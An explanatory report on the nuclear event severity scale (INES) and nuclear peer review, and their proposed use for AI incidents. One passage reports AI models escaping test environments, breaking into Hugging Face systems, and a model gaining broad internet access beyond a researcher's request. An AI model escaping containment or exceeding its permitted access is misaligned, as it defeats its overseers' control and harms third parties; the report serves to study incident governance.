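# Severity Scales for AI Incidents and External Peer Review of AI Developers

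## Why AI is being compared with nuclear power

Industries that can cause large accidents have built two safety tools that AI companies so far have only in rough form. A severity scale grades how serious an event was, using ordered levels with criteria for each, so that the public, experts and officials can judge it in common terms. In external peer review, a team that includes experts from other operators examines one operator's practices to find weaknesses before anything goes wrong. Nuclear power has the best-known example of each, and in 2026 academics and the heads of AI companies began to call in earnest for similar tools for AI.

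### Grading an event

Most people have a fair idea of how bad a magnitude 7 earthquake is, even if they know no seismology. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) serves the same purpose for events that involve radiation. Its levels run from 0, for events without safety significance, to 7, for a major accident, and its designers intended each step up to mean roughly ten times the severity. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is at Level 5. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, is at Level 7, which makes it about a hundred times as severe.

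The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear technology, maintains the scale. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2009) describes it as a way to help engineers, journalists and the public understand one another. A rating does not trigger an emergency response or create a duty to report, and the IAEA warns against using ratings to compare the safety of plants or countries.

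*AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method for assessing AI risk, defines severity as the magnitude or intensity of the negative impacts. Severity differs from likelihood, which is the chance that those impacts will occur. A plane crash, for example, is severe but rare. People who plan ahead need to know both, but someone who grades an event afterwards mostly needs to know its severity, because the event has already happened.

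Some of the most instructive events do no harm. Suppose the parents of a small child fit a lock on the garden gate, an alarm on the back door and a rigid cover over their swimming pool. One day the alarm's battery is flat, somebody has left the gate open, and the child walks out across the cover, which holds. Nobody gets hurt, but sensible parents would still take the event seriously. Engineers call the parents' arrangement defence in depth: several separate safeguards, so that one failure does not cause an accident. The event was a near miss, which means it caused little or no harm but could have caused much more if further safeguards had failed.

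The designers of INES faced this problem at the start. Most nuclear events are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody. The IAEA points out that if raters looked only at actual consequences, all of these events would sit at the bottom of the scale and the public would learn very little from it. Raters therefore also consider how far an event weakened the plant's defence in depth, and a harmless event can reach Level 3 on that ground alone.

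Broadly, an "incident" is any event in which a system caused harm or its safeguards failed, so a near miss counts as one. INES uses the word more narrowly, for Levels 1 to 3, and calls events at Levels 4 to 7 "accidents." For AI, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites OECD work that found definitions of an incident vary significantly. The same paper points to civil aviation, where international rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle. This principle helps because a near miss leaves no wreckage and investigators often depend on the people involved to speak up.

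### Looking for weaknesses before an event

Severity scales are used to rate incidents after they happen, while peer reviewers can look for weaknesses beforehand. In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the utilities fund, sends review teams to its members' plants. In an interview with Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, INPO executive Jeff Place said that when a team finds a large enough gap in a plant's performance, it writes an "area for improvement" that documents the gap and its causes, and INPO then works with the plant to close it. He said the teams judge plants against the industry's own standard of excellence, which goes beyond what the law requires.

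An audit checks a company's practices or claims against stated criteria and ends with a formal finding, so a company can fail an audit in a way that it cannot quite fail a peer review. An inspection is a check by officials with legal powers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) typically keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and sends others through the year to check whether valves close and pumps run, according to the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026). Regulation is the broader work of setting and enforcing binding rules, and the NRC can enforce its rules by revoking a plant's licence.

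American nuclear plants undergo both peer review and government inspection, which catch different problems. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC staff member told Nilsen. Place said that INPO examines matters the NRC typically leaves alone, such as how well a utility's head office performs. The balance may be shifting, as Nilsen saw an internal NRC proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent while keeping the resident inspectors. Nuclear self-regulation developed alongside a strong public inspectorate, which matters when it is used as a model for AI.

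### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and what followed

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a fairly minor cooling malfunction. Faulty instruments and alarms, together with poor training for emergencies, let it grow into a partial meltdown of one reactor. The health effects were very minor, but the accident damaged public trust in the whole nuclear industry, not just the company responsible. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, notes that public support for nuclear energy in the United States fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979.

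An industry committee on the follow-up to the Three Mile Island accident recommended that utilities establish an institute to deal with the problems of running plants, according to a contemporary account from the National Academies. The utilities founded the institute, INPO, before the end of the year. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for strict government standards, but added that a plant can meet every regulation and still be unsafe. It said the industry therefore also had to set and police its own standards of excellence, with independent evaluations, and named the new institute as a possible way to do this.

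After Chernobyl, nuclear operators in many countries drew the same lesson. In May 1989 the operators of nuclear plants in 31 countries signed the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, as The Christian Science Monitor's *NUCLEAR EXPERTS UNITE TO PREVENT FUTURE ACCIDENTS* (1989) reported. The Cold War had not yet ended, and the signatories came from both sides. WANO took many of its programmes from INPO, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. An international team carried out WANO's first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. WANO now has more than 125 members, who operate more than 460 reactors.

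The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a branch of the OECD, created INES because governments had no shared way to tell reporters how serious a nuclear accident was. Several accidents in the 1980s had drawn reporters from around the world. The agencies brought experts together to design the scale, drawing on ones that France and Japan already used. An earlier edition of the *INES User's Manual* dates its introduction to March 1990. By its twentieth anniversary, 69 countries had adopted it, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2010). Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened before the scale existed, so they were rated in hindsight. The designers knew about both accidents when they drew up the criteria, and they took care that lesser events would be rated clearly below Chernobyl.

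### The comparison in 2026

Scholars compared AI with nuclear power before newspapers did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes American nuclear power as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. It argues that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the risk of rare, catastrophic and highly publicized accidents like the one at Three Mile Island. Much of the harm would be to the industry's reputation, which gives each company a reason to care how its rivals behave. The paper also reports an argument that nuclear self-regulation has lasted only because the threat of more government regulation has persisted.

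AI systems then began to escape their developers' test environments. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that Anthropic described a similar case earlier in the year. A researcher had urged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. The model did so, then gained broad access to the internet. The escape is weak evidence of a loss of control because the researcher requested it, but the researcher did not ask the model to gain broad internet access.

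On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, citing the break-in at Hugging Face among his reasons. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), as part of his plan he wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, ongoing access like that of an employee. He said Anthropic would offer them desks, badges and laptops. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

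David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, explicitly compared AI with nuclear power in the Los Angeles Times the following week. Victor distinguishes two jobs that people group together as "regulation". One is learning about new risks and how to avoid them, which is INPO's job. The other is imposing binding rules and penalties, which is the state's job. Victor thinks embedded evaluators would do something like the first job, but without INPO's independence. Victor sits on INPO's advisory board, so knows the institute well and has some reason to think well of it.

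Bhardwaj, writing from outside the industry, similarly argues that the large AI firms are "hostages of one another", because one firm's recklessness can push the others to follow and one firm's accident can discredit them all. Both writers want companies to build a scheme of mutual scrutiny, and others proposed new bodies of various designs in the same months. But Victor doubts that the escapes so far have frightened anyone enough. AI companies would have to act after a handful of events that did limited damage, whereas the utilities acted after a meltdown.

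### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups, and the first three have little to do with power stations. The first group covers the early years of fission and the first attempts to control it, the second covers rivalry between states, and the third covers the international institutions and treaties that might contain that rivalry. A typical lesson comes from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance and rejected it. One of the reviewed studies concludes that rivals will refuse any AI agreement that looks like a similar attempt.

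Severity scales and peer review belong with the fourth group, on safety regulation within a country. This literature is fairly new and, in Hatz's reading, optimistic. Researchers in this group study regulators such as the NRC and its aviation counterpart. They recommend that AI developers settle in advance how much risk is acceptable, build a strong safety culture (the shared attitudes and habits that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety), and set up ways to investigate accidents and near misses. One paper advises developers to decide ahead of time which events they will have to report.

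The reviewed papers also describe where the analogy fails. A nuclear weapon is a narrow device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Software is hard to detect and count. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes faster than institutions can follow, and nothing has yet produced the agreement about its dangers that followed Hiroshima.

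Critics have made most of these points against one proposal, an "IAEA for AI". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the proposal on two of them. It argues that training a model takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy, which are hard to hide even if the model itself is intangible. It also argues that tests of a model's capabilities could provide evidence where governments disagree about the danger. The paper accepts that scientists have no consensus on the risks, especially those of models that do not exist yet.

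Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the two fields differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and because finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. This is fair, but almost any analogy would be useful by that standard. The sample is also skewed, since Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. Copying a working mechanism takes more than a useful vocabulary, because the two industries have to be alike in the ways the mechanism depends on.

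On that stricter test, some differences matter more than others. The invisibility of software is a serious problem for an inspector looking for a secret programme, but much less of one for a peer reviewer whom the company has invited in. Private leadership may even help, because INPO was created by the companies it reviews and has a board of utility chief executives.

The difficulties are greater for a severity scale. INES can grade large releases of radiation in a single unit by converting them to an equivalent amount of radioactive iodine, but no such unit covers a cyberattack, a biological weapon and a wrong diagnosis. The designers of INES also had Chernobyl to mark the top of their scale, and AI has had no accident of that size. INES also excludes malicious acts. Yet according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, the European Union's code of practice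 for general-purpose AI singles out four areas of high risk: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The danger in the first three comes largely from people who mean to do harm.

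## How the nuclear event scale rates an event

People who rate events on INES use a manual of about 200 pages, much of it worked examples based on real events. The current edition dates from 2008, and the NRC requires its staff to follow it. The IAEA has since drafted a revision that draws on the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident.

Raters assess an event's impact on people and the environment, on the radiological barriers and controls inside a facility, and on defence in depth. They work out a level for each area that applies, and the highest becomes the event's rating. The IAEA gives each level a name for use with the public.

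| Level | Name | Release to the air (terabecquerels of iodine-131 or equivalent) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | More than about 50,000 | Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Reactor fire at Windscale, United Kingdom, 1957 |
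| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | Fatal exposure of workers at Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | None set | Fire that disabled safety systems at Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | None set | Failure in the emergency power supply at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | None set | Theft of an industrial gauge with a small radioactive source |
| 0 | Below scale | None set | A reactor that shuts down normally after a fault |

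Level 1 covers only weakened defence in depth. Levels 2 and 3 cover more serious weakening, or fairly small actual consequences. Levels 4 to 7 always involve actual consequences, which can include a wrecked reactor as well as harm to people. The figures for radioactive release rise tenfold from one level to the next, as the designers intended. Nobody can measure weakened defences this way, so the factor of ten is more of an aspiration at the bottom of the scale.

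### People and the environment

For the largest accidents, raters estimate how much radioactive material escaped, in terabecquerels (trillions of radioactive decays per second). Some substances do far more damage per terabecquerel than others, so raters convert each one into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. A terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 of iodine-131, one of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000, and noble gases count as zero. The IAEA says the choice of iodine was somewhat arbitrary, but the scale began with power plants, where iodine-131 is usually one of the more significant substances in a release.

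In one of the manual's examples, which closely resembles the Windscale fire, a fire in a plutonium-producing reactor released 500 to 700 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 of caesium-137. Multiplying the caesium figure by 40 gives 800 to 1,600, and adding the iodine brings the total to between 1,300 and 2,300, which is Level 5.

The same calculation for an accident like Chernobyl gives 5.4 million, about a hundred times the threshold for Level 7. If the levels continued in steps of ten, Chernobyl would be at Level 9. INES stops at Level 7, so a very large accident and one many times larger get the same rating.

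Rating an accident only by the doses people received would make the rating depend heavily on the emergency response. In another of the manual's examples, about half the fuel pins in a reactor failed and the police quickly evacuated everyone within two kilometres. Nobody received more than 1 millisievert (a unit of radiation dose), so the event would be at Level 0 on doses alone. It is rated at Level 4 because the release was equivalent to 42 terabecquerels of iodine-131. Good emergency work does not lower the rating, even though it reduces the harm. An evacuation does not raise the rating either, because officials sometimes evacuate people as a precaution and the release turns out to be small.

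The IAEA keeps the definitions loose, with phrases such as "hundreds to thousands" of terabecquerels, because early estimates of a release are rough. It suggests boundaries of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 terabecquerels so that countries interpret those phrases the same way. Raters can issue a provisional level quickly and correct it later.

Smaller events rarely involve a large release, so for these raters do use doses. They start with the worst harm to any one person:

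- A death from radiation gives at least Level 4.
- A non-fatal injury, such as a radiation burn, gives at least Level 3, and so does a dose above ten times the annual limit for workers.
- A worker's dose above the annual limit gives at least Level 2, as does a dose above 10 millisieverts to a member of the public.

They then adjust for the number of people. For deaths or injuries, more than three victims add one level and more than about 30 add two. For doses that cause no injury, at least 10 people add one level and at least 100 add two.

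The 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, got its rating from the harm to people. A radiotherapy institute had moved out of its building and left a caesium source behind. Two people took the source for scrap and broke it open, and fragments passed among friends and relatives who were fascinated by the blue glow. Four people died. One death would have made the accident Level 4, but four made it Level 5. The amount of radioactivity released was only about a hundredth of what Level 4 requires, so on that measure alone the accident would have rated below Level 4. This part of INES combines how badly people were hurt with how many were hurt, which would transfer to other kinds of harm much more easily than the amount of radioactivity released.

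### Barriers and controls inside the plant

A reactor core can melt without much radiation reaching anyone if the containment building holds. Such an event would score very low for harm to people and at most Level 3 for weakened defence in depth. The IAEA thought this too low for a melted core, so INES has separate criteria for damage inside major facilities. An event is rated Level 5 if more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts. It is rated Level 4 if more than about 0.1 per cent of the core's radioactive contents escapes from the fuel, even if everything stays inside the building.

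Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 for this reason. The manual describes a matching accident in which more than 10 per cent of the fuel melted, the containment stayed intact, and the highest possible dose to anyone outside the site was 0.8 millisieverts. The release was far below the threshold for Level 4. The two-level gap between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl therefore does not measure a difference in a single quantity, because Chernobyl's rating is based on the radioactive material released and Three Mile Island's on the damage to its fuel.

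The same area covers spills and high radiation levels in workplaces. A dose rate above 50 millisieverts an hour in an ordinary working area gives Level 2, and one above 1,000 gives Level 3, whether or not anyone was there. The IAEA treats a large spill as a sign that managers have lost control of their material, even if many other barriers still protected the public.

### Counting the safeguards that were left

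Defence in depth determines the rating of most events and is the part of INES closest to what an AI scale would need for near misses. An event with no actual consequences cannot be rated above Level 3, because it only made an accident more likely. For events at most facilities other than operating power reactors, raters assess how much more likely using what the IAEA calls the safety layers approach.

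Raters begin with the maximum potential consequences, which are those of the worst accident physically possible if all the relevant safeguards failed, even if the plant's designers did not plan for it. These consequences depend on how much radioactive material is present and whether anything, such as a fire or explosion, could spread it. They are determined by the kind of work, not the details of the event. A small research reactor holds too little material for an accident above Level 4 even if everything fails, while a power reactor holds enough even when it is shut down.

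Raters then count the safety layers that were still working. A layer can be a physical barrier, an automatic system, or a procedure people carry out. As a rule of thumb, it should fail no more than about once in 100 times it is needed. It must also be independent of the other layers. Two pumps that can each do the whole job count as two layers, but as one if they share a power supply with no backup. Two sensors that feed the same automatic door lock count as one. Regular checks are not a layer by themselves, since somebody must also be able to fix what the checks find.

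Independence matters because independent layers are much less likely to all fail together. If three independent layers each fail once in 100 times, all three will fail together about once in a million times. If a single fault can disable all three, and that fault occurs once in 100 times, they will fail together about ten thousand times as often. Raters count layers rather than calculating these probabilities for each event, which is quicker and needs less data.

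Finally, they read the rating from a table, which is Table 11 in the manual.

| Safety layers remaining | Worst possible accident: Level 5, 6 or 7 | Worst possible accident: Level 3 or 4 | Worst possible accident: Level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom row also limits how high a near miss can be rated for each kind of activity. If the worst accident an activity could cause is Level 4, a near miss there is rated Level 2 at most.

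A few exceptions keep trivial events at Level 0. Raters assign Level 0 if a plant suffers the kind of disturbance its designers expected during its lifetime and all the safeguards work, or if a safeguard was degraded but still within the plant's authorised limits. They can also choose Level 0 when only one layer is left, provided it is exceptionally reliable, such as a deep pool of water that would take many days to boil away. If inspectors find a crack in a component, raters work out the rating as if the component had broken, then lower it according to how unlikely the break was.

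Three of the IAEA's worked examples involve the same design of reactor, which has been shut down but needs cooling because its fuel still gives off heat. Cooling water flows through two separate lines, each with valves that close when the pressure gets too high. In all three cases, the pressure rises, the valves close and the cooling stops. An alarm sounds, the operators lower the pressure and reopen the valves, and the temperature never exceeds its limit. The worst possible accident in each case is Level 5 or above, so the first column of ratings applies.

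In the mildest case, the plant's steam generators are also available to remove heat, and the water would warm up very slowly. The rater counts four layers, which gives Level 0. In the next case, the steam generators are open for repairs, but the operators have five hours to act. That is long enough to make their response very reliable, so the rater counts the two cooling lines as two layers and rates the event Level 2.

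In the last case, the reactor has only just shut down. The steam generators are still out of use, and the operators have much less time for a fairly complex task. Both cooling lines now depend on the same people doing the same job quickly, so the rater counts only one effective layer. The event is rated Level 3, although the fault and the repair were the same as in the Level 0 case and neither event caused damage.

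The ceiling matters in another example, from a plant that handled highly radioactive waste set in glass. Staff moved a container of the waste into a cell while the shield doors were open. A system of keys, radiation-triggered locks and a programmable controller should all have prevented this, but all failed. The only remaining layer was a permit system that required anyone who entered to wear a personal alarm. The worst possible outcome was a fatal dose to a worker, which is Level 4, so the event is rated Level 2, the highest rating it could have received.

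Counting safety layers takes judgement. In one of the manual's examples, radioactive liquid at a recycling plant flowed into an unshielded pipe near some workers. The workers had four separate ways to learn of the danger, but all four protected them only if they left. The rater still counted at least three layers, because the workers were well trained and it was hardly conceivable that all of them would ignore every alarm. A stricter rater might have counted one. The example also contains an error. It gives a basic rating of Level 1 for three layers, although the manual's own table gives 0, and then reports a final rating of 0. Since even the IAEA's specialists can make mistakes with the table, it is less surprising that officials have sometimes disagreed about real events.

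### Power reactors in operation

The scale has a separate method for running reactors. Engineers around the world analyse their safety in much the same way, so the IAEA can give more specific guidance. Raters do not need to work out the maximum potential consequences, because any running power reactor could have an accident at Level 5 or above if everything failed.

The method uses two ideas from safety analysis. An initiator is an event, such as the loss of grid electricity, that disturbs normal operation and requires the safety systems to act. A safety function is one of the three jobs those systems must do: control the nuclear reaction, cool the fuel and confine the radioactive material. An accident happens only when there is an initiator and the safety systems fail to perform one of these functions adequately in response.

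Raters therefore establish whether an initiator occurred, how often the plant's safety analysis expects that kind of initiator, and how well the relevant safety function could have worked. An "expected" initiator occurs more than once in 100 years on average, a "possible" one between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and an "unlikely" one less than once in 10,000 years. The safety function can be fully available, at the minimum the operating rules allow, merely adequate, or inadequate. The IAEA sets out the ratings in two tables, combined here.

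| State of the safety function | Initiator occurred: expected | Initiator occurred: possible | Initiator occurred: unlikely | No initiator: expected | No initiator: possible | No initiator: unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum allowed | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adequate | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inadequate | 3 or more | 3 or more | 3 or more | 3 | 2 | 1 |

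An initiator's rarity has opposite effects on the rating in the two halves of the table. If a rare initiator actually occurs, the rating tends to be higher, because the plant's first defence is to prevent such events. If a safety function was weak but no initiator occurred, rarity lowers the rating, since the plant was less likely to need that function. If an initiator occurs and the safety function is "inadequate", an accident has happened, so raters use its actual consequences, and the level may be well above 3.

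Suppose a plant has four diesel generators in case the grid fails. If the grid fails and all four start, or if one fails a routine test, the event is at Level 0. But if staff discover that all four have been out of order for a month, the event is probably at Level 3 even if the grid never failed in that time, because losing the grid is an expected event and the plant had no other backup.

In one real case, errors in a plant's electrical switchyard during a test caused a fault that cut the reactor off from the grid. The voltage inside the plant jumped to about 120 per cent of normal and knocked out two of the four battery-backed power supplies. Without them, two of the four emergency diesel generators could not connect. The reactor shut down properly and the remaining cooling was more than enough, but the control room lost many of its readings. After about 20 minutes, staff restored the missing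 power by hand. Investigators later found that the surge could easily have knocked out all four supplies.

The initiator was a reactor shutdown, which is an expected event. The operating rules allowed the plant to run for a limited time with two of the four systems unavailable, so the safety function was at the permitted minimum. In this case the table allows Level 1 or 2. The rater chose Level 1 because all the cooling equipment worked once somebody switched the power over, then added a level because one shared weakness threatened all four supplies, which made the final rating Level 2. The case closely resembles the one at Forsmark, which the IAEA also lists at Level 2 with common-cause failure as a factor.

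The rater then assessed the event again, because it had exposed a weakness that would have mattered more if the plant had lost all outside power. With the same surge, none of the diesels could have connected automatically, and the operators would have had about 40 minutes to connect them by hand. The rater judged this only just adequate and again chose the lower of the two available levels. That choice was generous, because the general guidance reserves the lower level for cases where some spare protection remains and points to Level 2 when a function is only just adequate. The higher level would have led to the same final rating, but the choice shows how much discretion the tables leave to the rater.

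### Adding one level

Both methods begin with a basic rating, which reflects only the equipment and procedures that failed. Raters may then add one level for a common-cause failure, inadequate procedures or a poor safety culture. Each of these can weaken several safeguards at once, so counting the safeguards that still work may overstate the remaining protection.

A common-cause failure may have done little damage so far, but the same fault may be present in other equipment. Missing or misleading instrument readings can also count, since they can lead operators to mishandle several systems. The IAEA's example of inadequate procedures is Three Mile Island, where the operators' instructions did not fit the kind of coolant leak they faced.

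Safety culture is harder to judge, so raters look for concrete signs, such as breaking the plant's operating limits, ignoring a procedure without approval, or letting an event happen again because nobody learned from it. In one example, a plant took one of its three backup systems out of service for about six hours. The rules required staff to test the other two immediately, but they did not. Later tests showed both had worked all along, so the basic rating was 0, but the breach of the rules raised it to Level 1.

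These additions can raise an event by only one level, however many of the problems apply. Raters must not count a problem twice, so a common-cause failure that already lowered the number of layers cannot also add a level. The rating cannot pass the ceiling for the activity, and it can reach that ceiling only if one more failure or expected event would have caused an accident. The IAEA wants raters to judge safety culture quickly rather than hold a long inquiry. They can revise the level if the evidence emerges later.

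### What the scale leaves out

INES covers safety, not security, so the IAEA excludes malicious acts and other security-related events. It also excludes military activities. Raters still grade the theft of a radioactive source, because a missing source can hurt people whatever the thief intended. A stolen source of the most dangerous category is at Level 3 until someone finds it. The IAEA also uses Kyshtym and Windscale as examples despite the military exclusion, although both sites made plutonium for weapons.

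According to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a short public guide, raters also should not use the scale for events in which people are deliberately given radiation as part of medical treatment. They can still rate an event in which hospital equipment exposes a member of staff. The manual's first example, rated Level 2, is an electrician who was working above a hospital ceiling when somebody tested a radiotherapy machine by pointing it upwards.

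Finally, INES covers only radiation hazards. If a worker at a nuclear plant dies from a fall or an electric shock, the event gets no rating. At plants that enrich uranium or make it into fuel, the main danger from a leak is the chemical toxicity of uranium and fluorine, so a leak that poisoned many people could still get a low INES level.

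## Who assigns nuclear ratings and where they have gone wrong

The country where an event happens, not the IAEA, assigns its rating. According to the IAEA, almost 80 countries have appointed an INES national officer. These experts oversee how their country rates events, usually review each rating, and post the results on an IAEA website. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), a guide for national authorities, also describes an advisory committee of senior experts. The committee clarifies the rules and reviews reported events to see where countries need more guidance, but it does not issue ratings.

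The IAEA recommends that, within each country, the plant's operator propose a rating and the regulator agree to it. The operator knows the plant best, but the public may not trust it to rate its own accident. The IAEA warns that operators may feel pressure to rate an event too low, and regulators to rate it too high. Some operators have added to this pressure by using INES ratings to measure their performance. People can then spend a long time arguing over whether an event belongs at Level 0 or Level 1, even though the message for the public in either case is that the event was not very significant.

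Countries take part voluntarily. The IAEA strongly encourages them to tell one another, within 24 hours if possible, about events at Level 2 or above and any event that attracts international interest. A final rating should replace any provisional one, ideally within six months.

A government can still keep an event secret. *Meltdown or Mishap?* (Biello, 2008) describes a near-accidental nuclear chain reaction at Nuclear Fuel Services, an American company. The plant closed for seven months, but secrecy rules aimed at terrorists kept the news from the public. Gregory Jaczko, then an NRC commissioner, said, "Certainly, in my view, this was something we should have reported initially."

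The IAEA warns against using the ratings to guide emergency decisions or to compare plants or countries. A rating describes what has already happened, while officials deciding whether to evacuate a town have to consider the weather, the number of people nearby and what the plant might do next. Comparisons are unreliable because countries report minor events differently and serious events are too rare to give meaningful statistics.

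### Fukushima's changing ratings

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. A tsunami then flooded the backup generators. Once the batteries ran down, the operators could neither cool the fuel nor read their instruments. *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011) lists by date the different ratings the accident received over the next month.

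| Date in 2011 | Source of the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Japanese authorities | Level 4 for reactor unit 1 |
| 14 March | French nuclear regulator, unofficially | Level 5 or 6 |
| 18 March | Japanese authorities | Level 5 for each of units 1, 2 and 3, and Level 3 for unit 4 |
| 12 April | Japanese authorities | Level 7 for units 1, 2 and 3 together, and Level 3 for unit 4 |

Outsiders doubted the Level 5 ratings at the time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* pointed out that Three Mile Island was also rated Level 5, although only one reactor had melted there. Fukushima involved three reactors and exposed fuel in storage ponds.

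The move to Level 7 followed new estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped. *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* (Dalton, 2011) gives the regulator's figures as 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137. Together these are equivalent to 374,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, more than seven times the threshold for Level 7.

Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) made clear that conditions at the plant had not suddenly become worse, but the announcement made many people fear that they had. Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, thought the higher rating should have come a week or two earlier. The delay damaged public understanding, which INES exists to improve, but it probably did little physical harm. Without needing a rating, officials had already evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres and stopped people from consuming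 contaminated milk and spinach.

Japan also changed what it counted as an event, rating the three reactors separately in March and together in April. The accident would have reached Level 7 either way, because if three reactors released 374,000 terabecquerels between them, at least one must have released about 125,000 or more, which is Level 7 on its own. But the public could not tell the total release from three separate Level 5 ratings, and in a smaller accident the choice could decide the level. Three reactors that each released 20,000 terabecquerels would be at Level 6 if rated separately and at Level 7 if rated together.

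The IAEA later suggested that raters could reasonably have announced "at least Level 3" in the first days, and "at least Level 5" once it was clear that fuel had melted. The loss of cooling was enough for Level 3 because it had so badly weakened the plant's defence in depth. Nobody knew at first whether the fuel had melted, which could have meant Level 5, or how much radioactive material had escaped, which could have meant anything up to Level 7. Japan instead announced exact levels and had to raise them twice.

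### Magnitude and intensity

Fukushima was rated level 7, the same as Chernobyl, although Japan's regulator estimated that it had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material. Merrifield suggested that the rating was too high, partly because Japan had evacuated people promptly and the Soviet Union had not. Merrifield was by then an executive at a company with nuclear business, which may have influenced this view. INES is designed to exclude the quality of an evacuation, and the rating was correct for the size of the release. The problem is that level 7 is the highest rating, so Chernobyl cannot be rated above Fukushima.

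In *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, the geophysicist Smythe (2011) proposed a replacement for the top of the scale and argued that INES confuses magnitude with intensity, which earthquake scientists keep apart. An earthquake has a single magnitude, which describes its size at the source. Its intensity describes the effects at a particular place, so it can vary widely from one town to the next. INES reports both releases and doses as the same kind of level.

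Smythe's scale uses only the release to the air:

M = log₁₀(20R)

M is the magnitude and R is the release in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or its equivalent. Each whole step in M is a tenfold increase in the release, and the scale has no upper limit. The factor of 20 aligns the scale with INES. A release of 500 terabecquerels, the top of INES Level 4, gives 20 × 500 = 10,000, or 10⁴, so the magnitude is 4.0.

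For Fukushima, Smythe used an estimate of 1,592,000 terabecquerels. Multiplying by 20 gives about 31.8 million, and the logarithm of that is 7.5. Chernobyl, at 5.2 million terabecquerels, comes out at 8.0. The difference of 0.5 means that Chernobyl released about three times as much on these figures. Estimates for Fukushima published during 2011 run from 630,000 terabecquerels upwards, which gives magnitudes from 7.1 to 7.5 (Smythe 2011, *Appendix*). All of them place Fukushima below Chernobyl, which INES cannot do.

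Smythe gives Three Mile Island a magnitude of 7.9, well above Fukushima, which is hard to believe. Smythe distrusted the official figure for the release and used one ten times as high. The more basic problem is that Smythe does not seem to have converted the figure to its iodine-131 equivalent. Most of what escaped was noble gases, which count as zero in the IAEA method that Smythe adopted. The mistake also affects Smythe's forecast of an accident of magnitude 7 or more every 12 to 15 years, which was based on four in about 60 years. Without Three Mile Island there were three, or one every 20 years.

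The scale also leaves out most of what INES covers. The fatal accident at Tokaimura, rated INES Level 4, has a magnitude of only about 1.6. A near miss releases nothing, so it has no magnitude. Smythe's formula could usefully separate the largest accidents, but it could not replace the lower half of INES.

### Ratings compared with costs

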